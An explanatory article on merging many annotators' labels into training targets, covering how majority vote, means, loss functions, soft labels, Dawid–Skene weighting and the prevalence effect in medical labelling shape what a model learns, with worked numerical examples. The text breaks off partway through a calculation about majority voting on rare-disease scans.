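# Averaging Human Labels: When the Typical Judgement Is the Wrong Prediction

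## What does a model learn when it is trained on many people's labels?

Many artificial intelligence systems learn from human judgements. Radiologists outline tumours on scans, moderators rate how hateful a comment is, and paid workers pick the better of two chatbot answers. Training then adjusts a model to match these judgements as closely as possible. Because people make mistakes and disagree, teams that build such datasets often ask several people to label the same item and merge their answers into one, usually by averaging them or counting votes.

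An annotator is a person who judges items to produce training data for a model. One annotator's judgement of one item is a label, which may be a category, a score or a choice between two answers. Merging several labels of the same item produces an aggregated label. Models trained on such data tend to predict the typical judgement, which may be the mean, the median or the mode (the most common value). Statisticians call these measures of central tendency. The typical judgement is often what the user needs, but it can be the wrong answer, for instance when only a few annotators recognised a disease, or when people who understood a comment still disagreed about whether it does harm. Merging the labels is only partly responsible for this problem, though critics tend to blame it.

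### One comment, ten labels

Suppose ten annotators score a comment under a news article for harm, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe). Six give it a 1 and four give it a 5.

A team makes many decisions before it has those ten scores. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects, and they divide the work into four stages. The team first designs the task by selecting the comments, defining "harm" and deciding whether annotators will see the rest of the thread. It then recruits and trains annotators and collects their labels. Next it assesses quality, mostly by measuring how often annotators agree with one another. In the last stage it either improves the labels or settles on the final ones, and it keeps all ten scores or reduces them to one. Several interviewees believed that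 some items in their data were genuinely ambiguous but still produced a single label for each because the next step of the project required one.

The type of label usually determines how labels are merged. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes the common practice as majority vote for two-way categories and the mean for rating scales, and calls both "averaging". Majority vote keeps the label that most annotators chose, so it turns the ten scores into a 1, while the mean turns them into 2.6. A team could also try adjudication, in which reviewers settle the disagreement by looking at evidence or discussing it, and they might end at 1 or at 5. Or the team could keep the whole distribution, 60% on 1 and 40% on 5, as a soft label.

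During training, the model receives the comment and produces a prediction. A loss function measures the error between the prediction and the target, and the training procedure changes the model's parameters to make the total loss over all items as small as possible. *Rubric-Guided Fine-tuning of SpeechLLMs for Multi-Aspect, Multi-Rater L2 Reading-Speech Assessment* (2026) contains an ordinary example. Five raters scored recordings of language learners reading aloud, on scales from 1 to 10 for accuracy, fluency and prosody. The researchers averaged the five scores for each aspect and trained a model to minimise the squared difference from that average. The training target therefore doesn't show whether the raters disagreed, even if one gave a recording a 4 and another gave it a 9.

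Merging combines labels within a single item, while the loss works across every item that the model cannot tell apart. Two comments that look the same to the model must receive the same prediction, so the model can end up predicting an average even when nobody averaged the labels beforehand.

### The same split for four different reasons

Why did four people give the comment a 5? There are at least four explanations, and each calls for a different response.

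The annotators may disagree because the four were careless and skimmed the comment or clicked the wrong end of the scale. The comment may also be ambiguous. If it says only "Oh, that's just perfect" and nothing shows whether the writer is being sarcastic, attentive people will read it differently. The annotators may also differ in what they know, if the comment contains a coded insult that four of them recognise and six have never seen. Or they may have different values, so that all ten see that the comment mocks a religious practice but disagree about whether that kind of mockery is harmful.

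The aggregated label is the same in all four cases, but the right answer differs. If the disagreement comes from carelessness, the right answer is 1. If it comes from unequal knowledge, the right answer is 5 and the majority is wrong. An ambiguous comment has no correct score until somebody supplies the context. Where values differ, someone has to decide whose judgement should count, or else report the split. Keeping the soft label doesn't distinguish the cases either, since it is 60% and 40% in all four. To tell them apart, a team needs to know who gave which label, why they gave it, and whether they would give it again.

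Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turn this into a statistical model. Where an item has one true answer, they treat the label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* as the product of four things:

μⱼ (the true answer) + βⱼ (the item's difficulty) + ρᵢ (the annotator's stable tendencies) + σᵢⱼₜ (a momentary lapse)

For categories, this sum sets the probability of a correct label. In their example for ρ, annotators are asked twice whether vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. One with medical knowledge answers "true" both times, and one without it answers "false" both times. In their example for σ, an annotator is asked twice whether Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and gets it right once and wrong once. For tasks without a single true answer, they add a term δᵢⱼ for the annotator's own settled reading of the item.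 For example, one person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does. These terms match the four explanations above closely but not exactly, because ρ also covers habits such as strictness, and δ covers any stable difference of interpretation, whether or not it comes from values.

Harvey and colleagues sort the problems by remedy instead. They recommend retraining or removing annotators who ignored the instructions, rewriting instructions that left the answer open, and reprocessing the data or dropping the item when an item lacks the necessary information. They cite a study of annotation managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Refusing to pay people treats them poorly and doesn't fix unclear instructions.

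The available evidence suggests that less disagreement is plain error than the traditional practice assumes. The annotators behind *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, reviewed and classified their own disagreements. They had at first chosen exactly the same answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that were different but compatible, agreement was at least 72% on every question, and they judged most of the remaining disagreements to be subjective. *Position* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) reports an earlier finding that annotators comparing chatbot answers disagreed on over 30% of examples in two datasets, and that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

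In an analysis by Chew and colleagues, the definition of error determined whether errors varied more across items or across annotators. The researchers used 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.74 across items and 0.30 across annotators, on the model's log-odds scale. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, but part of that link is built in because the measure of ambiguity came from the labels themselves. When the researchers instead counted only the labels that annotators later rejected as their own, the standard deviation was 0.05 across items and 1.19 across annotators,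 though four annotators are too few to estimate the last figure precisely.

The boundaries between kinds of variation are not always sharp. Fleisig and colleagues point out that an annotator from the group a comment attacks may score it far from the mean because she knows more about what it implies. Her label is biased in the statistical sense, but that does not show she is mistaken, and the label may reflect both her knowledge and her values. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, separates random from systematic variation because only systematic variation has a structure that a model can learn. Expertise and conviction usually produce such a structure, unlike slips of the mouse.

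### What each loss function rewards

Suppose the team keeps all ten labels and the model must give the comment a single number, *c*. The best value of *c* depends on the loss function.

With squared error, the derivation takes two lines:

L(c) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − c)²

dL/dc = −(2/n) Σ (yᵢ − c) = 0, so c = (1/n) Σ yᵢ

The solution is the mean of the labels, and it minimizes L because L is a U-shaped curve. For the comment, the mean is 2.6, a score that none of the ten people gave and that probably none of them would accept.

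Minimising absolute error, the distance |yᵢ − c|, gives the median. Raising *c* by a small step increases the loss by that step for every label at or below *c* and reduces it by the same step for every label above, so the best position has as many labels on one side as on the other. At *c* = 1, raising *c* adds six steps to the loss and removes only four, so *c* stays at 1. The median would still be 1 if the four annotators who saw severe harm had answered 2 instead of 5.

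If the loss only counts the labels that the prediction fails to match, the best prediction is the mode. The mode is also 1 here, though the median and mode often differ. The table below gives the average loss on the ten labels for three possible predictions.

| Prediction | Squared error | Absolute error | Share of labels missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.40 | 1.60 | 40% |
| 2.6 | 3.84 | 1.92 | 100% |
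| 5 | 9.60 | 2.40 | 60% |

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general theory and a simulation that shows what happens when people ignore it. Three imaginary forecasters predict a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. A statistician knows how the simulation generates the prices and always forecasts the true mean. A pessimist forecasts 0.05 every day, and an optimist forecasts 5. The statistician's squared error is much lower than the pessimist's, at 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist's absolute error is slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.97. The statistician does worse on absolute error despite forecasting the mean correctly, because absolute error rewards forecasts of the median, which is less than half the mean in this skewed series.

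Models that sort items into categories usually train on a different loss, cross-entropy. For a single target label, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that label. If the team has already taken a majority vote, the comment's only target is "1", and the loss is smallest when the model gives "1" all the probability. Training on majority labels therefore pushes the model towards the mode.

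Training on majority votes also changes how confident the model becomes. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) studies this in a simplified setting with two possible labels, where annotators label independently and share one underlying rule. A model trained on majority votes roughly matches the probability that the majority gets the item right, which is higher than the probability that any one annotator does. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of calling a certain kind of comment harmful. The majority vote is then "harmful" 65% of the time with three annotators, 75% with eleven, and about 98% with 101. As more annotators vote on each comment, the model becomes more confident even though people are as divided as before, so its calibration, the match between its stated probabilities and what people actually say, gets worse.

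Majority vote can still be a reasonable choice when a team doesn't know much about how its annotators behave. Cheng and colleagues find that training on every individual label gives better calibration and faster learning than majority vote if the model's assumptions about how annotators label are right. If those assumptions are wrong, adding annotators stops improving classification when training on every label, while majority vote keeps improving slowly.

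Cross-entropy can also take the full distribution as its target. Write *p* for the shares of annotators who chose each label and *q* for the model's probabilities. Then

H(p, q) = −Σ p log q = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term on the right, the entropy of the labels, measures how divided the annotators are, and the model cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from theirs. It is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the annotators' disagreement. For the comment, a prediction of 60% on 1 and 40% on 5 has a loss of 0.67 (with natural logarithms), while a more confident prediction of 90% and 10% has a loss of 0.98.

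*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of target on three datasets, covering sentence inference, politeness and ambiguous photographs. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' distribution on all three. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on sentence inference and did not change detectably on the others. The paper reports an average reduction in divergence of 32%, but its results show that figure only for the photographs. The reduction works out at 16% for politeness and 13% for sentence inference.

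A model that predicts a distribution has not escaped the choice of a centre, because most users still want one answer. The choice has moved from training to prediction. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, give the example of a language model that guesses the star rating behind a short product review and puts 30% on one star, 30% on three and 40% on five. The mode is 5, the median 3 and the mean 3.2. Language models commonly return something close to the most likely answer, which is the right policy if only exact hits count and the wrong one if the distance matters. Switching to the median reduced the average error on Amazon reviews from 0.495 to 0.474 stars for the smallest model they tested and from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest, so the benefit was real but shrank as models improved. (Labels that compare two chatbot answers bring in yet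 another summary, related to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks an option by how often people prefer it to the others.)

### Why predictions vary less than labels

Everything so far concerns a single comment. Across a whole dataset, there is another pull towards the centre, which would exist even if each item had a single annotator who never made a mistake.

Let Y be the label and let X be everything about an item that the model can use. The law of total variance splits the variation in labels into two parts:

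Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

E[Y | X] is the average label among items that look the same to the model. The first term is the variation between groups of such items, and the second is the variation within the groups. Under squared error, the best prediction for an item is its group's average. The variance of these predictions equals the first term, so it is smaller than the variance of the labels by the second term.

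Suppose harm scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, and the model explains half their variance. The variance of the scores is 1.2² = 1.44, so the predictions have a variance of 0.72 and a standard deviation of about 0.85. This is the best that a model with this information can do under squared error, and forcing the predictions to spread out more will increase the error.

The shortfall is largest at the ends of the scale. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, work out its size for linear regression by least squares, the standard method for fitting a straight-line relation. Among items whose true label is *y*, the average prediction is

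mean + R² × (y − mean)

where R² is the share of variance that the model explains. With a mean of 3 and an R² of one half, items labelled 5 receive an average prediction of 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and items labelled 1 receive an average prediction of 2. The very harmful comments come out as fairly harmful and the harmless ones as slightly harmful.

The standard deviation of the predictions shrank by a factor of 0.71, while the distance from the mean shrank by a factor of 0.5. Both figures are correct. The spread of predictions shrinks by the square root of R², but items at the end of the scale are predicted even closer to the mean, both because predictions are compressed and because they track the labels imperfectly. As a result, some items labelled 5 get predictions in the middle of the scale or below it.

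Whether this is a bias depends on which way one reads the table of results. The comments that the model scored 4 have labels that average 4, as they should, so a moderator who starts from the model's scores has no cause for complaint. But the comments that people labelled 5 have predictions that also average 4. A moderator whose job is to catch the worst comments is in effect starting from the labels, and will find that the model scores those comments too low.

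Lee and Chen propose a version of regression that removes the second problem by requiring that items labelled 5 receive an average prediction of 5, and likewise for every other label on the scale. This requirement increases the error substantially when the model has little information. In the example, the best predictions that meet it would have a standard deviation of 1.70, wider than that of the labels, and a mean squared error of 1.44 instead of 0.72, the same error as predicting 3 for every comment. Correct averages at each label can be worth the larger error, particularly when researchers use the predictions as data in another analysis, but spreading out the predictions does not help the model identify which comments are harmful.

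### Merging, loss or missing information

A model's scores may cluster in the middle because the team merged the labels, because the loss function rewards a central value, or because the model lacks the information to tell items apart. Keeping all the labels fixes only the first problem.

Squared error shows why. For any set of labels with mean ȳ,

Σ (yᵢ − c)² = Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² + n(ȳ − c)²

The first term on the right does not contain *c*, so training cannot affect it. The best prediction is ȳ whether the model receives the ten labels or only their mean, provided each item carries the same weight. A team that stores every individual label and then trains with squared error on single scores will still get 2.6 for the comment. To benefit from the separate labels, it needs a loss that lets the model predict a split, such as cross-entropy over the five scores.

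Merging labels does change how good the model appears. In the earlier example, the labels had a variance of 1.44, of which the model explained 0.72. We can assume that half of the remainder, 0.36, is disagreement between annotators about the same comment, and that the other 0.36 is real differences between comments that the model doesn't capture. If the team averages over a very large number of annotators, the disagreement disappears from the targets and their variance falls to 1.08. The model's predictions haven't changed, but they now explain 67% of the variance instead of 50%, and the gap between their spread and that of the labels has narrowed because the labels vary less.

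Missing information alone can make a model's predictions vary less than the labels it was trained on. Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, trained a model to predict how experts would rate practice conversations between, for example, a medical student and an actor playing a patient. Each of the 195 conversations had one expert's rating as its target, so there were no ratings to average. The correlation between predictions and ratings was about 0.53. In linear regression by least squares, the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the labels equals this correlation, so the predictions of a model this accurate should have only about half the standard deviation of the experts' ratings. (The estimate is rough, since the published figure is a rank correlation averaged over three sets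 of conversations.) The fitting method also penalises large weights, which narrows the predictions a little further. More raters per conversation would have made the targets steadier, but the model would still have had only a transcript and some measurements of voice and face to go on.

Cross-entropy does not solve this problem either, and it can make it harder to notice. Suppose a model cannot distinguish a hundred comments because their meaning depends on threads it never receives. In context, sixty are plainly harmless and forty plainly vicious, and annotators who read the threads agree on every one. The best soft prediction for each comment is 60% on 1 and 40% on 5, the same as for the original comment, where the annotators were split. Nobody can tell from the prediction alone whether people disagree or the model lacks information.

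A model's scores can be less spread out than people's even when the model has not been trained on the dataset's labels. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) gave 18 openly available language models 1,000 school essays and the official marking guide, and asked for scores from 1 to 6. The spread of the typical model's scores was 0.62 times that of the human scores. Essays that people had marked 1 received 2.15 on average, and those marked 6 received 4.00, though the second figure is less certain because only ten essays in the sample had a 6. Combining models did not help, because they all compressed the scale in the same way. The experiment does not establish why, and we should be cautious about attributing the compression to averaged labels.

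Human marks rose steeply with essay length, while the models' marks followed length much less. Rangel and Davalos used 100 essays with human marks to map the average score of the three best models onto the human scale. Agreement with the human marks reached 0.621, where 1 is perfect. When they also gave the mapping each essay's length, agreement rose to 0.758, about the level that two human markers reach with each other. Supplying this missing information helped far more than rescaling the scores did, though length is a crude basis for grading and a school might not want a marker that relies on it.

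## When is the average a good answer?

Averaging has a good record when people make different mistakes about the same fact. In the best-known example, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth, England, guessed what an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. In *Vox Populi*, the statistician Francis Galton (1907) analysed the 787 legible entries. The median guess was 1,207 lb, which was 9 lb (0.8%) above the true weight, which he gave as 1,198 lb.

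Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found small errors in Galton's figures. The median guess was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb, so the median was 11 lb too high. The mean, which Galton published only after a reader asked about it, was exactly the ox's weight. Galton had preferred the median on democratic grounds, because a majority of the competitors would have called any other figure too high or too low. But the low guesses were further from the median on average than the high ones, which pulled the mean below the median and, in this case, to the true weight.

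The individual guesses were much worse, with a standard deviation of about 62 lb. As with the ten harm scores, their average squared error is their variance plus the squared error of their mean, so the mean can never do worse than the guessers do on average. But the mean will be close to the truth only if the errors cancel. If the 787 guesses were independent and had no shared bias, the mean would typically miss by 62/√787, or about 2 lb, so a close result was to be expected, though an exact hit took a little luck. Galton thought the conditions were favourable because the judgements were "unbiassed by passion and uninfluenced by oratory", and the fee discouraged jokers.

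### Counting votes

Many labels are categories, which a team can count but not average. The classic argument for counting comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who in 1785 studied majority votes between two options, exactly one of which is right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, his theorem assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another and that each has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

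Take five independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time. Their majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942

The majority vote of five fairly careless annotators is right 94.2% of the time, so it makes fewer than a third of the errors that one of them would make alone. The majority is right 89.6% of the time with three annotators and 96.7% with seven.

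Working alone does not make annotators independent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because people who never meet can still share evidence, concepts and working conditions. Two annotators looking at the same blurred photograph, for example, are likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that annotators are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 40% of the time on the rest, which are confusing. Each annotator is right 80% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right only 85.7% of the time. Adding annotators lowers that figure, to 85.6% with seven and towards 80% as the number grows without limit, because the majority then gets every clear item right and every confusing item wrong. Condorcet's two assumptions don't both hold for the pooled items, since the annotators do better than chance but their errors aren't independent. The votes may well be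 independent within the confusing items, but there the annotators do worse than chance.

### What shared errors cost

For numerical judgements, we can calculate the cost of shared errors exactly. Let each of *n* judgements have an error with variance s², and let any two errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the mean adds up *n* variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rs², and divides the total by n²:

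Var(mean) = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding annotators shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below rs². With s = 1 and r = 0.2, the variance for a hundred annotators is 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.01.

| Annotators | Variance if r = 0 | Variance if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
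| 100 | 0.01 | 0.208 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.2008 |

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) expresses the same result as an effective number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)r). At r = 0.2, a hundred annotators are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that number above five. A team with ten annotators would therefore gain more by halving the correlation, which reduces the variance to 0.19, than by hiring ninety more similar annotators. A bias that all the annotators share on every item, such as general strictness, remains in the average at full size no matter how many annotators there are.

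Correlations this large occur, at least among language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on the same 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Human annotators may resemble one another less than language models do, but a team can measure the correlation between their errors in the same way if it has trusted answers for some of the items.

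### Learning who makes which mistakes

A plain vote gives every annotator the same weight, though some are more accurate than others and some err mostly in one direction. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to account for these differences when the right answers are unknown. Their motivating case was patient records, where several doctors take a patient's history and may record different things.

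The Dawid–Skene method estimates each annotator's error pattern and the true labels together. An error pattern is a small table that gives, for each true category, the probability that this annotator will choose each possible label. If we knew the true labels, we could fill in the tables by counting. If we knew the tables, we could work out the probable true labels. We know neither, so the method alternates between them:

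1. Make a first guess at the true labels, usually from each category's share of the votes on each item.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and estimate how common each category is and how often each annotator gives each label to items of each category.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each category for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In step 3, the probability that an item belongs to category *k* is proportional to

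πₖ × θ₁ₖ × θ₂ₖ × … × θₙₖ

where πₖ is the share of items in category *k*, and θⱼₖ is the probability that annotator *j* would give the label they actually gave if *k* were the true category.

The result can overturn a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example with two categories, where 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two annotators label an item 1 and a third labels it 2. The first two often say "1" when the truth is 2 (40% and 30% of the time), while the third says "2" for only 10% of the items that are really 1. The two products are

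category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Scaling the values so that they add up to one gives category 2 a probability of 0.89. This is only partly because category 2 is more common. If the categories were equally common, its probability would still be 0.66, because the third annotator's label is stronger evidence than the other two combined.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method where annotators have different error patterns. In simulations in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote with three, five or seven votes per item. The advantage fell to 3.0 to 3.5 points when no annotator was adversarial, and rose to 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed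 positive items more often than they raised false alarms.

However, the simulated annotators voted independently, as the method assumes, and real annotators may not. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project where annotators labelling names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones. Dawid–Skene multiplies the annotators' probabilities, so it would count each of those misses as separate evidence that there was no name.

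### When a plain majority is the best rule

Knowing annotators' error rates may not change the answer. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) compares majority vote with the best possible rule, which uses the annotators' error rates and how common each category is to pick the more probable label. The main results assume that there are two categories, that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and that the annotators all have the same error rates, do better than chance and make their mistakes independently.

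When annotators mistake each of two categories for the other equally often, majority vote matches the best rule on every item if and only if both categories are more common than the annotators' error rate. If annotators are wrong 20% of the time, for example, the rarer category must make up more than 20% of the items.

A close vote shows why. Suppose three of five annotators call a comment harmful, and each annotator is right 80% of the time. The two "harmless" votes cancel two of the "harmful" ones, and the remaining vote is evidence of 4 to 1 that the comment is harmful. If 30% of all comments are harmful, this one has a 63% chance of being harmful, and the majority is the best guess. If only 10% are, the chance is 31%, and the best guess is "harmless" despite the vote.

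One simulation had three annotators, each right 70% of the time, and two categories that made up 20% and 80% of the items. Majority vote was right 78.6% of the time and the best rule 84.1%. Giving every item the more common label would have been right 80% of the time, without any annotators. When the categories were equally common and each annotator was right 90% of the time, majority vote, the best rule and every other method in the comparison scored 97.1%.

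When annotators make one kind of mistake more often than the other, the condition also depends on the number of votes. In another simulation, one category made up a tenth of the data. Annotators recognised 90% of the items in that category, but also wrongly put 40% of the other items in it. Majority vote was right 67.8% of the time, compared with 83.1% for Dawid–Skene and 91.5% for the best rule.

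On real data, majority vote often did better than Dawid–Skene. One dataset had two equally common categories, 20 labels for each of 500 items, and annotators who were right only 64% of the time in either category. Majority vote agreed with the best rule on every item and was 94.2% accurate (the match with the five-annotator example is a coincidence). Dawid–Skene scored 63.2% there and 50.2% on a similar dataset where majority vote scored 88.7%. A score of 50.2% on a two-way question is no better than tossing a coin, and because majority vote did well on the same labels, it suggests that the fitting went wrong. A team without correct answers to check against might not notice. On a third dataset, with an 88–12 split between categories, Dawid–Skene scored 94.0% and majority vote 90.5%.

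### Everyday photographs

Sorting photographs of ordinary objects comes close to the ideal case. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, such as frogs, ships and lorries. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected three labels for each training picture. Single annotators were wrong about 18% of the time, but the majority label was wrong for 9.03% of pictures. All three annotators agreed on 60.27% of pictures and were nearly always right when they did. The published error rates imply that they agreed on a wrong label for about 0.5% of all pictures.

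Even here the errors were not fully independent, because some pictures are easier than others. If annotators with these error rates erred independently, they would all be correct on about 56% of pictures. The actual figure was about 60%.

With more labels, the vote came closer to the official answer. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) collected 511,400 labels for CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, about 51 for each, from people who completed a training round and regular attention checks. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, reports that the most common label differs from the official one for only 0.8% of the pictures. Some of these differences are probably due to errors in the official labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and asked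 five workers to check each one. They found errors in 0.54% of CIFAR-10's test labels and 0.15% of those in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

Merged labels can also make better training data. In *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022), models did better with merged labels when each picture had about 50 labels and roughly 7% of them were wrong. With three labels per picture and 18% of them wrong, models did better with separate labels.

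The labels of ImageNet, a much harder collection with 1,000 categories, are still in dispute. Northcutt and colleagues found errors in 5.83% of its 50,000 validation labels, but they checked only those their algorithm had flagged. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. Guo compared their labels with an earlier relabelling and found that the two agreed for 86% of images on whether the original label was right. The two relabellings therefore differ on 14% of images, which is roughly the share that either one marks as mislabelled.

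Even careful annotators would run into much of this trouble. Volkov and colleagues found several valid labels for 33.3% of the images and none for 3.8%. One picture labelled "barbershop" shows a barbershop, a television and two kinds of clock. For such images, a vote measures which object people notice first. Other images have a single right answer that few people know. A snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper was really a sidewinder. More votes from non-experts would not have helped, because the two species look almost identical to them. The team identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

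### What the successes have in common

Averaging worked for the ox and for small photographs because each had one true answer and people's errors were independent enough to cancel. The annotators also did better than chance. They need to do so on the kind of item being labelled, not just overall, so averaging doesn't suit questions that most people get wrong or findings that most annotators miss.

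Taking the majority vote also means treating both kinds of mistake as about equally bad. In the earlier example, where only 10% of comments are harmful and three of five annotators called a comment harmful, the probability that it was harmful was 31%. A moderator should leave that comment up if the two mistakes are equally bad, but remove it if leaving up a harmful comment is more than 2.25 times as bad as removing a harmless one. If only two of the five had called it harmful, the probability would be just under 3%, and removing it would make sense only if a miss were more than 36 times as bad as a false alarm. Few moderators would accept that ratio, but a doctor deciding whether to order a second scan for a possible tumour might.

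## Why do rare cases go missing?

About three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America are likely to have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. A team that trains a model on such scans can lose those few cases in three ways. The annotators may overlook a cancer because they so seldom see one. If one annotator notices it and the others don't, a majority vote discards the correct label. Even with perfect labels, a model that always gives the most likely answer may never predict cancer, because "healthy" is the most likely answer for almost every scan.

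### People overlook what they seldom see

People miss a larger share of targets when fewer items contain one. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, after their term for the share of items that contain a target. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in a tenth of images or fewer. People miss even more of the rarest targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

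When targets are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner and to demand stronger evidence before they report one. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that false alarms usually fall along with correct detections, which fits both explanations. Inattention also contributes. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

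Professional experience doesn't protect people from the effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners, and they list many remedies that failed, such as making people wait before answering. In their own experiment, 102 students looked for a T among misshapen Ls, and one in ten screens had a T. Adding 50 screens on which Ts were common, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the rare Ts on the ordinary screens. The students also took longer to decide that a screen had no T (2.99 seconds instead of 2.76), and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Later experiments suggested that the benefit hardly extends to targets unlike those on the extra screens. A hospital that added scans of known tumours to its radiologists' workload might therefore improve their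 detection of only that kind of tumour.

The prevalence effect also appears in tasks that don't involve searching. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students judged whether pictures of single white blood cells showed blasts, which in this task meant cancerous cells. The students knew what share of the cells were blasts. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the blasts. Taking the majority vote of seven judgements per picture reduced both misses and false alarms in almost every condition, but at 10% prevalence it increased misses because the students were already wrong about most blasts.

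Answering "no" more often when blasts are rare is partly sensible. An unclear cell is less likely to be a blast in a batch with 10% blasts than in one with 50%, so someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should take that into account. But a team that collects labels to find blasts has a different aim. It may also count the rarity twice if both the annotators and the model lean towards "no".

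Epping and colleagues tested remedies in a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. One image in five was a blast. The platform mixes in images with known answers, which it uses to give feedback and award prizes. When 20% of these feedback images were also blasts and users answered yes or no, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts. Combining nine answers per image reduced that to 28%, and neural networks trained on the combined labels missed 24% of the blasts in new images. When half of the feedback images were blasts, people and networks missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms.

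Another group of users gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The researchers adjusted each person's estimates, averaged nine of them per image, and then adjusted the averages. Both adjustments used the same formula:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here *p* is the original probability and *f* the corrected one. The number β shifts all the estimates up or down, α stretches or compresses them, and the images with known answers determine both. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, adjusting only the individuals' estimates produced averages that missed around 55% of the blasts. In one set of these averages, about three-quarters of the images that scored between 29% and 43% were blasts, so the scores contained useful information even though they were below one half. Adjusting the averages as well reduced the misses to about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of the other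 cells.

### How a vote discards a correct flag

Suppose 200 of 10,000 scans (2%) show a disease. Three annotators label every scan independently. Each flags 40% of the diseased scans and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a person or system detects, so each annotator has a sensitivity of 40%. Precision is the share of flagged scans that are true cases.

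A majority vote flags a scan if two or three annotators do. The chances of that are

diseased scan: 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

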